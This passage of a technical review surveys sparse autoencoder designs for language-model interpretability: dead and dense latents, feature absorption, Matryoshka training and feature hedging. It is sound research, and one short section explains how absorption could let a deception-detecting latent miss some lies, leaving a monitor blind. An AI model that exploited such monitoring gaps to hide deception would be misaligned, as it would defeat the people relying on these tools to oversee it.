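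Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for latents that were always negative and 0.89 for those that never reached the top k. Training can revive some dead latents as b approaches the average, but only slowly. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps.

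The auxiliary loss does not solve this problem because it also applies ReLU to the dead latents, so a latent whose value is always negative still gets no gradient. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75 percent of latents were dead at the end of training without the auxiliary loss and about 25 percent with it. Starting b at the centre of the activations kept the share of dead latents near zero. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents also matched 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred dictionary with four times as many latents matched 73.

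Bricken and colleagues had already used this remedy in 2023, initialising b at the centre of the activations, but some later work left the step out. It made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia, whose activations have small averages. Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tested, so outliers are mainly a problem in other kinds of model.

Centring failed on Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, where about 58 percent of latents were still dead after training. In this model, 4 of 4,096 directions carried 99 percent of the variation in activations, and only latents close to those directions could rank in the top k. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions eliminated the remaining dead latents.

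### The geometry of the dictionary

Chaudhry and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the L1 penalty. Under this penalty, when a dictionary contains many similar directions, a small change in the activation can completely change which latents give the lowest loss. A single-step encoder cannot track these jumps, so it leaves some useful latents inactive, and these then receive no gradient. Their adaptive elastic net includes a penalty on squared latent activations, which is meant to make the best set of latents change more smoothly.

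On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and an L0 of about 128, 39 percent of the elastic net's latents were dead, compared with 80 percent of TopK's. But the TopK autoencoder was trained without the auxiliary loss that people normally use, so this does not show that the elastic net beats TopK as normally trained. The comparison is also a weak test of the proposed cause, because TopK has no L1 penalty.

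The elastic net also reconstructed activations much less well than TopK. It explained 47 percent of the variance with about 80,000 live latents, while TopK explained 66 percent with about 26,000. Keeping more latents alive does not by itself make a dictionary better. Chaudhry and colleagues suspect that too little training text caused some of the remaining deaths, because latents for rare features need many tokens before they have any examples to learn from.

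Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the encoder instead. For each latent, they calculate the dot product of its encoder row and decoder direction. In ordinary autoencoders, these values fall into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0, and latents in the second group tend to be harder to interpret. Their method rebuilds each encoder row from a freely trained vector a:

```
e = a + d (1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²
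```

This keeps e · d equal to 1 throughout training. A matched encoder and decoder start with this property if each direction has length 1, but they can lose it during ordinary training. On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, the change reduced dead latents from about 20 percent to near zero in ReLU dictionaries of 4,096 latents, without resampling or an auxiliary loss, and it also improved reconstruction. Brzozowski and Chung report similar reductions in dead latents for TopK and BatchTopK, but these are the designers' own tests on two fairly small models.

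The table shows how much death rates vary within a single design. The ranges cover different L0 levels.

| Design | Language model | Width | Measures against death | Dead latents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | GPT-2 small | 2 million | None | Up to 90% | Gao and colleagues |
| TopK | GPT-4 | 16 million | Matched start and auxiliary loss | 7% | Gao and colleagues |
| TopK | Pythia-70M | 4,096 | No resampling or auxiliary loss | 2–14% | Chaudhry and colleagues |
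| TopK | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | No resampling or auxiliary loss | 80–88% | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| Adaptive elastic net | Pythia-70M | 4,096 | Changed penalty | 1–7% | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| Adaptive elastic net | Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | Changed penalty | 39–55% | Chaudhry and colleagues |
| ReLU | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | Aligned encoder | Near 0% | Brzozowski and Chung |

### Latents that fire too often

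The opposite fault is a dense latent, which fires on a large share of tokens, often defined as more than 10 percent. Dense latents are a tiny part of the dictionary, but they are often among the latents active on a token. If 70 latents each fire on 20 percent of tokens, an average token has 14 of them active.

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why JumpReLU's penalty allows this. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so penalizing it controls only their total. Two latents that each fire on 10 percent of tokens add as much to the penalty as one that fires on 19 percent and another that fires on 1 percent. TopK has the same weakness because it fixes only the number of active latents.

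Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency p:

```
penalty:  λ × sum over latents of ( p + p² / p₀ )
```

The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. If p₀ is 0.1, the term raises the penalty by a tenth for a latent that fires on 1 percent of tokens and multiplies it by six for one that fires on half of them. On a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the term almost eliminated dense latents and barely changed the frequencies of the others. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with standard JumpReLU at the same L0, but compared well with TopK and Gated.

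When Smith and colleagues gave frequent latents more weight in the average score, the penalty's effect on interpretability was neutral to positive. They were still unsure whether the penalty was an improvement, because it might just split one obscure dense latent into several less frequent ones that are equally obscure. It might also remove latents that represent something real.

There is good evidence that many dense latents represent something real. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions of an autoencoder's dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B. A new autoencoder trained on what remained learned almost no dense latents. Dense latents still appeared when they removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents instead. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense latents. Dense latents therefore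 come from the activations, although this test alone does not show what they mean.

Many of these latents form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had seen such pairs in GPT-2 small and suspected a training failure, in which one latent cancels the other's false firings. Sun and colleagues think instead that each pair represents a single line, which takes two latents because a latent's strength cannot be negative.

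Some dense latents have clear roles. Several track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or whole text, which a model may need at every token. One latent near the end of Gemma 2 2B fires on 16 percent of tokens and mainly affects predictions of words beginning with R. Of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with that letter. A pair of latents tracks how uncertain the model's next-token predictions are, and removing the pair reduces that uncertainty. A penalty that suppresses every dense latent could make this information harder to find.

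Other dense latents seem to change meaning between texts. One pair of latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards each side of such pairs and asked a language model judge which side's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest results, the judge could not decide in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages. A fixed label would therefore be misleading for these latents, even though they affect what the model writes.

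## Why sparsity splits concepts and leaves gaps in them (2023 to 2024)

A dictionary can have accurate activation strengths and no dead latents but still divide concepts badly, through feature splitting or feature absorption. Favoring few active latents encourages both problems, and the 2024 designs still do this.

### Splitting: a fault or a finer view

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing width on the same activations and found that families of related latents in the wider dictionaries replaced single latents in the narrower ones. Three latents replaced the single base64 latent. One fires on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary ASCII characters. Latents for mathematical text in general gave way to latents for particular kinds of mathematics. The members of a family have similar decoder directions, so they form a visible cluster.

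If these distinctions exist in the language model, a wider dictionary just shows the model in finer detail. Chanin and colleagues describe a harmless case where one latent fires on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on those beginning with a capital "L". Both latents are easy to find, and a classifier that uses both detects the letter much better than one that uses either alone.

But the training objective could also produce splits that the language model does not make. In that case, a wider dictionary would have more latents without revealing more features. Inspecting the latents cannot settle this, because a narrow latent can look meaningful either way. One way to test it is to train a sparse autoencoder on artificial data with a known number of features.

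### A random dictionary that beats the correct one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a data set with two features. Each activation is a list of 100 numbers, equal to either a fixed vector μ or its opposite, −μ, plus random noise. The vector μ has length 2, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of 1. Anyone who knew μ could tell the two kinds of activation apart more than 95 percent of the time.

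The ideal dictionary has two latents, one pointing along μ and the other along −μ. For each penalty weight λ, Makelov and colleagues searched for the encoder scale and bias that gave this dictionary the lowest loss. They compared it with an untrained dictionary of 1,000 latents, whose directions they drew at random from the same distribution as the data. They tuned only the encoder scale of this random dictionary.

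The random dictionary had a lower combined reconstruction error and L1 penalty at every λ up to about 7. Above that, the penalty is so strong that even the ideal latents fire on fewer than 2 percent of activations. More data would not reverse the result, because the random dictionary does not depend on a training sample. The wide autoencoders that Makelov and colleagues trained on this data also learned solutions with many active latents.

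The noise probably explains the result. The squared length of an activation averages 104, with 4 from μ and 100 from the noise. The ideal latents lie on a single line, so they can account for at most 5 of the 104 on average. A thousand latents pointing in many directions can also reconstruct some of the noise, which lowers the loss. A split dictionary can therefore score better on the training objective than a correct one, although language-model activations may contain much less noise of this kind.

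Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One of the model's components represents whether the name to predict came first or second. Two vectors computed from labelled examples, one for each order, were enough to describe and change this property. Autoencoders trained on the same activations used ten or more latents for it, each firing on a small group of sentences with no clear meaning in common.

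Similar latents appeared with different training data and random starting values, so overfitting cannot be the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues caution that the order of the names may not belong in the best sparse description of these activations, in which case the split would not be a failure. Checking whether the split latents affect the model differently could test this, but Shi and colleagues found no study that had done so.

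### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied the first letter of words, a property with a known answer for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples of words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to detect one property. They then searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, for the latent closest to each probe.

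In one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, the latent for words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. The latents in every dictionary scored lower on average than the probes.

The S latent fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead. The probe detects the S in "short", and the model can name the word's first letter, so the information is in the activation.

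This second latent also supplies the missing S. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. That is about a fifth of the S latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction as the S latent would have.

To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set each latent to zero in turn, a procedure called ablation. Each time, they measured the difference between the model's score for S and its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they first removed the S direction from the "short" latent. So for this word, the model was getting the first letter from a latent that most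 people would label simply "short".

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues used this test to calculate an absorption rate. A token counts as absorption if the probe detects the letter but none of the letter's main latents activate. One other latent must also point at least slightly in the probe's direction and have a much larger ablation effect than any other. The rate is the number of tokens that meet all these conditions divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Harmless splits, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", do not raise the rate because both latents count as main latents.

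Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, L1 autoencoders for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B. Average rates reached about 0.35 and tended to be higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Letter latents in dictionaries with a low L0 were precise but missed many words, and raising L0 reduced the misses but produced more false positives.

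The rate probably understates the problem, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent still fires weakly. But Shi and colleagues point out that Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the test reports absorption wrongly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt. All of these rates concern first letters, so they may not hold for other concepts.

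### Why the training objective rewards absorption

Absorption can lower the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Suppose a parent feature is present on 40 percent of tokens, and a child feature is present on 60 percent of those tokens and on no others. The parent then occurs alone on 16 percent of tokens and with the child on 24 percent. Let the parent's direction be (1, 0) and the child's (0, 1), each with a strength of 1. There are two ways to build the dictionary:

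```
                           encoder row     decoder direction
separate    parent latent    (1, 0)          (1, 0)
            child latent     (0, 1)          (0, 1)

absorbing   parent latent    (1, −1)         (1, 0)
            child latent     (0, 1.41)       (0.71, 0.71)
```

When both features are present, the activation is (1, 1). The absorbing parent latent has a value of 1 − 1 = 0, so it does not fire. The child latent fires at 1.41 and contributes 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), which is (1, 1) apart from rounding. When only the parent feature is present, the activation is (1, 0), and only the parent latent fires.

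| Features present | Share of tokens | Activation | Strengths, separate | Strengths, absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | (0, 0) | None | None |
| Parent only | 16% | (1, 0) | Parent 1 | Parent 1 |
| Parent and child | 24% | (1, 1) | Parent 1, child 1 | Child 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the absorbing one is sparser:

```
L0, separate:     0.16 × 1  +  0.24 × 2      =  0.64
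L0, absorbing:    0.16 × 1  +  0.24 × 1      =  0.40

L1, separate:     0.16 × 1  +  0.24 × 2      =  0.64
L1, absorbing:    0.16 × 1  +  0.24 × 1.41   ≈  0.50
```

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a number δ moves the dictionary gradually from separate latents (δ = 0) to full absorption (δ = 1). In their proof, the child's decoder direction becomes longer as δ rises. L1 autoencoders usually keep these directions at length 1, but the conclusion still holds with that restriction. The L1 cost of a token with both features is then

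```
(1 − δ)  +  √(1 + δ²)
```

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Every small step towards absorption lowers the penalty without harming the reconstruction, so training has a slope to follow. As Shi and colleagues note, the proof compares only dictionaries within this one family, and some other dictionary could have a lower loss still.

A small experiment by Chanin and colleagues supports the derivation. They trained an L1 autoencoder with four latents on four artificial features whose directions were at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, it learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Absorption therefore does not require superposition, since the features' directions did not overlap.

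The gap can be partial when the parent's strength varies. A child latent that has absorbed its parent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so it cannot represent a parent that is stronger on one token than on another. In a second experiment, which varied the parent's strength, the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference. With the child at a strength of 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, and they also found it when the child occasionally occurred without its parent.

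A strong penalty can also make the children disappear into a shared latent. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this case, in which "fruit" and its children "apple", "banana" and "pear" end up with a single direction. They calculate when one shared latent costs less than k separate latents for k active children, under a penalty of λ per active latent:

```
λ  >  α² k / (k − 1)
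```

Here α measures how much each child differs from the shared direction. If leaving out each child's difference adds α² to the squared error, the shared latent adds kα² in error and saves (k − 1)λ in penalty, which gives the formula. With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and about 0.31 for five. On artificial data, the formula predicted the change to within 15 percent in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. The "short" kind of absorption has no such threshold in the example above, because it adds no reconstruction error there and any positive penalty favours it.

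### Why TopK and JumpReLU do not prevent it

The hard-threshold designs fix shrinkage because they limit the number of active latents (L0) instead of their total strength (L1). This also strengthens the incentive for absorption, which in the parent-and-child example reduces L0 by more than a third but L1 by only about a fifth. JumpReLU penalizes L0 directly, so absorption lowers its loss. TopK has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another latent that can reduce the error elsewhere.

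Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with BatchTopK, the variant that fixes the average number of active latents. They used 12 artificial features at right angles to one another. The parent and child had the example's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and each of the other ten features occurred independently with probability 0.15. With k set to 2, the autoencoder clearly absorbed the parent into the child's latent.

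An average activation contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.64 = 2.14 features, slightly more than two latents can represent separately. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit. A larger k would have removed this particular pressure to absorb, but Chanin and colleagues note that TopK autoencoders fail to learn the correct features in such small examples when k is too large.

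The Gemma Scope autoencoders, which all use JumpReLU, show that the problem also occurs outside artificial data. Hard thresholds could even make some gaps worse, because they may set a parent latent to zero when partial absorption has left it firing only weakly. Reducing absorption therefore requires changing what the latents have to learn, which Matryoshka training aims to do.

### Whether latents are basic units

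Sparsity can also combine features that have no parent-and-child relation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue".

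The 2023 work had raised the hope that a wide enough dictionary would contain the model's true features. For that to be true, the dictionary should not miss any features, and its latents should not break down into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues tested both requirements.

Leask and colleagues' first method, called stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already represents that information, and the latent should replace its counterparts there rather than join them. To avoid testing every combination, they classified each latent in the larger dictionary by its highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2 small, they treated latents below 0.7 as new.

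Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 were new, meaning they had no close counterpart in a smaller dictionary of 768 latents. One of them fires on "make sure", and its closest counterpart in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10 percent. Differences between training runs cannot explain so many new latents, because 94 percent of latents had a counterpart when Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same width.

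Wider dictionaries therefore find information that narrower ones miss, and splitting is only part of what changes with width. But some latents in the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues examined such combinations by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first. The first was trained on GPT-2 small and had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A rugby latent contained sports, Ireland and words starting with R. The parts for starting letters resemble the S direction inside the "short" latent.

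The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. In another test, a language model read descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. The parts also closely resembled the latents in a 3,072-latent dictionary trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined units that a smaller one keeps apart.

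This is good evidence that latents change with width, but weaker evidence about the language model's own units. Shi and colleagues point out that the similarity threshold divides a continuous range, and that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder directions without testing how the model uses them. The meta-SAE is also a sparse autoencoder, so its parts may be no more basic than the latents it breaks down. It left nearly half of the variance unexplained, and Leask and colleagues studied only two fairly small language models.

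They recommend choosing a width to suit the task. When they used single latents to classify text, the effect of width on accuracy varied across the eight data sets they tested.

### The risk in using a latent as a detector

A gap matters most when someone uses a latent to check that a behaviour is absent. People usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, which can reveal false positives but not the cases where it should fire and doesn't. In the worked example, the absorbing parent latent is correct every time it fires, but it misses 60 percent of the tokens that contain its feature.

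Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where this would be serious. For example, a latent for deception might fire on many kinds of lie but not on false claims about money, because a latent for financial fraud has absorbed that part. A monitor that watched only the deception latent would miss those claims. Turning off the deception latent would not prevent them either, because the fraud latent would still supply the deception direction.

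Such gaps are also hard to find by testing. First letters are easy to label, so Chanin and colleagues could train a probe and list every word a latent missed. Finding the gaps in a deception latent would require a large, varied set of texts already labelled as deceptive or honest. Anyone with such a set could train a probe to detect deception without using the latent.

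## Matryoshka training and the reduction of absorption (2024 to 2026)

Absorption reduces the number of active latents by leaving a general latent inactive wherever a more specific one can also represent its feature. Matryoshka training penalizes this, because the first latents in the dictionary must also reconstruct activations without the later ones. Noa Nabeshima and, separately, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed the method for sparse autoencoders in December 2024. Nabeshima and Bussmann were then joint first authors of the main paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The name refers to Russian nesting dolls and comes from an earlier method for training vectors that remain useful when cut short.

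### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. The largest that Bussmann and colleagues trained has 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 the next, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full set. Training adds up the squared errors of all five:

```
reconstruction from the first m latents:   x̂_m = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m
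loss:   sum over the five sizes m of ‖x − x̂_m‖²   +   α × auxiliary loss
```

Here f₁ is the strength of the first latent and d₁ is its direction. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same strength in every dictionary that contains it. BatchTopK chooses the active latents, and the auxiliary loss is the usual one for dead latents. A latent among the first 2,048 affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the fifth. Early latents therefore tend to represent general properties that matter on many tokens, so later latents can represent more specific ones.

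The parent-and-child example from the previous section shows how Matryoshka training affects absorption. The parent feature occurs alone on 16 percent of tokens and with its child on 24 percent. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent, and the full dictionary contains both the parent and child latents.

| Dictionary | Error of the parent latent alone | Error of both latents | L0 |
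|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.24 × 1 = 0.24 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Absorbing latents | 0.24 × 2 = 0.48 | 0 | 0.40 |

When both features are present, the activation is (1, 1). The separate parent latent reconstructs (1, 0), which misses only the child, so the error is 1. The absorbing parent latent is inactive, so the inner reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. In an ordinary autoencoder, only the last two columns affect the loss, and absorption gives the lower loss. When the inner error is included, absorption saves 0.24 active latents but adds 0.24 to the error. It then lowers the loss only if the penalty per active latent is greater than 1, and a penalty that high would suppress a feature of strength 1 anyway.

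This protection depends on the parent and child latents being in different groups. If both are in the last group, every nested dictionary contains either both or neither, and training favors absorption as before. One remedy is to choose the group boundaries at random for each batch, so that any two latents are sometimes in different groups. Bussmann and colleagues tried this with dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. The results were similar to those with fixed boundaries or slightly worse, so they used fixed boundaries for Gemma 2 2B.

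### From a toy model to Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka training on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could occur only if its parent did. In an ordinary autoencoder with 20 latents, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. The Matryoshka version recovered the features almost exactly, and its parent latents stayed active whichever child was present.

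They then looked for the same pattern in a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on words for girls and women, including "she", "her" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own latent and the general latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents with the same average sparsity had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its general latent still fired on both names. This is a single example, but it shows that a wide dictionary can keep a general latent intact while also having latents for its special cases.

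The main test used activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and Chanin and colleagues' first-letter task. At an L0 of 40, with dictionaries of 65,536 latents, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | About 3 | About 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90 percent and splitting almost disappeared. Explained variance fell by two percentage points, so reconstruction error rose by about 7 percent. Some loss is expected because absorption uses a limited number of latents efficiently. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either reconstruction.

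Matryoshka latents also overlapped less than BatchTopK latents. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions, as Leask and colleagues had done. It explained 42 percent of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55 percent in the BatchTopK directions. This suggests that the Matryoshka autoencoder had fewer combined latents of the "blue square" kind.

Matryoshka had no advantage on models trained only to play chess or Othello, where researchers know the state of the board and can check whether the latents represent it. At an L0 of up to 150, it performed about as well as ReLU, Gated and TopK designs, and above that it did somewhat worse on chess. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so 150 active latents is a lot for it. But these models are one of the few tests where the right answers are known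 for many features at once, and a method that recovers features better in general should have done better here too.

The extra reconstructions made training take about 50 percent longer. Using ten nested dictionaries instead of five reduced absorption slightly further, but it made the language model much worse at predicting text from the reconstructions and made the latents harder to interpret. With three dictionaries, the results were closer to those of BatchTopK.

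### The SAEBench comparison

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven designs under the same conditions in SAEBench. The designs were ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually makes it more like a count of active latents. They trained more than 200 autoencoders on the same text in the same order, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 levels from 20 to 1,000. The activations came from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M.

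SAEBench has eight tests. Loss recovered measures reconstruction, and an automated test checks whether a language model can predict from a description where a latent fires. Sparse probing looks for single latents that detect a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Another test measures absorption. The other four involve changing latents:

- RAVEL tries to change one fact about something without changing others, such as the country Paris is in but not the language spoken there.
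- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender to tell professors from nurses. It turns off a few latents related to gender and checks whether the classifier improves.
- Targeted probe perturbation turns off the latents for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse.
- Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge of biology while leaving other knowledge intact.

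The absorption test is a revised version of Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test that works in every layer. Instead of ablating latents, it measures how much each one contributes along the direction of a linear probe for the letter. It starts with the latent that best identifies the letter and adds others if they clearly improve the classification. These are the letter's main latents, and their number serves as the measure of splitting. If the probe detects the letter but the main latents supply less of its direction than the activation contains, the score for that token is:

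```
absorption score = A / (A + M)

M = contribution of the main latents along the probe's direction
A = positive contribution of all other latents along it
```

If the latent for S contributes 2 on the word "short" and other latents contribute 6, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. The overall score averages this over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, counting tokens without absorption as zero. Unlike the original, this version counts absorption that is partial or shared among several latents. But in the settings Karvonen and colleagues used, even a tiny contribution from another latent counts, so accidental overlap with the probe can raise the score.

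All six newer designs had less absorption than the ReLU design on Gemma 2 2B, and Matryoshka had the least. Matryoshka was also best on RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. These results are for an L0 of about 40 to 200. Above 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the alternatives.

The designs ranked differently on reconstruction. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK was best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. Gated reconstructed better than P-annealing but had more absorption. Anyone choosing a design by reconstruction alone would have missed the one with the least absorption.

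As dictionaries got wider, absorption rose in the other designs, but Matryoshka's score, averaged over L0 levels from 40 to 200, got only slightly worse. All the dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens regardless of width, so the wide ones had less text per latent, and longer training might change their scores.

The pattern did not hold for Pythia-160M. Tests that depend on labelled concepts, including absorption, gave substantially different results, and Matryoshka no longer had an advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents spelling, professions and similar concepts too weakly for the tests to work. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that SAEBench's evidence for Matryoshka comes mainly from one layer of one language model.

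SAEBench is also not fully independent of the designers of Matryoshka training, because Karvonen and Nanda worked on both papers. Researchers with competing methods later provided a more independent check.

### Feature hedging

The main objection to Matryoshka training is that its inner dictionaries are narrow. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features together, even if this makes its latents less accurate. They call this feature hedging, and it results from the pressure to reconstruct. It gets worse in narrower dictionaries, unlike absorption, which results from the pressure for sparsity and gets worse in wider ones.

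The parent-and-child example shows why. Suppose a dictionary has one latent, which fires at the same strength whenever the parent is present. If it points along the parent, it is correct but misses every child. The direction with the lowest squared error is the average of the activations on which it fires. Since the child is present on 60 percent of them, that average is (1, 0.6):

```
                              parent alone       parent and child
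parent only, (1, 0):          0.16 × 0       +   0.24 × 1       =   0.24
with some child, (1, 0.6):    0.16 × 0.36    +   0.24 × 0.16    ≈   0.10
```

The mixed latent more than halves the error. A sparsity penalty does not prevent the mixing, because the latent fires on the same tokens whether or not it is mixed.

In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the full dictionary's loss penalizes this mixing, but not always enough to prevent it. The child latent can add the missing 0.4 when the child is present, but it cannot remove the extra 0.6 when the child is absent. This leaves an error of 0.16 × 0.36, or about 0.06, in the full dictionary. The two errors add up to about 0.15, still lower than the 0.24 for correct latents. So the loss that prevents absorption in this example also rewards hedging.

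Chanin and colleagues observed hedging in small experiments with one latent and two features. When the second feature could occur only with the first, and did so 20 percent of the time, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first than without it, the latent contained a negative amount of the second. A strong L1 penalty prevented mixing only when the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone. Adding a second latent eliminated the mixing when the features were merely correlated, but it leads to absorption when one feature can occur only with the other.

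One test for hedging in language models added 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continued training. If an old latent had been partly representing a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should lose that feature's component. The measure of hedging was how much the old directions changed along the new ones, minus the change expected along 64 random directions. A copy without the new latents was trained on the same text so that ordinary drift could be excluded.

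On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a single added latent came to represent style sheets linked from web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", the HTML attribute used for such links.

These measurements suggest that hedging is a problem in a typical Matryoshka autoencoder, because its smallest dictionaries have between 128 and about 2,000 latents. But the measurements come from ordinary autoencoders, and the amount of hedging in a Matryoshka autoencoder also depends on how strongly the larger dictionaries counteract it.

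### Balancing the two faults

Hedging and absorption affect a parent latent's encoder in opposite ways. Hedging makes the latent fire more strongly when the child is present, and absorption makes it fire less strongly or not at all. Chanin and colleagues therefore suggest giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that the two effects cancel out:

```
loss:   sum over m of β_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²   +   α × auxiliary loss
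```

Setting every β to 1 gives ordinary Matryoshka training, and setting every β except the last to 0 gives an ordinary autoencoder. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. No single weight could do this when the children occurred on 2, 20 and 50 percent of the parent's tokens. At the best weight, about 0.17, the parent latent still contained some of the most common child and had a small gap for the rarest.

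Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents with five nested sizes on Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by a constant factor at each step down in size. A factor of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary about a third of the full weight, worked better than either an ordinary autoencoder or standard Matryoshka on splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. But removing spurious correlations worked better with more weight on the inner dictionaries, a result they could not explain.

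Bussmann and colleagues had also tried lower inner weights and decided against them because absorption increased. But they set each dictionary's weight in proportion to the number of latents it adds. With their usual five sizes, this would give the smallest dictionary only about 6 percent of the weight of the largest, so the two results are compatible. A moderate reduction seems to help, while a large one increases absorption.

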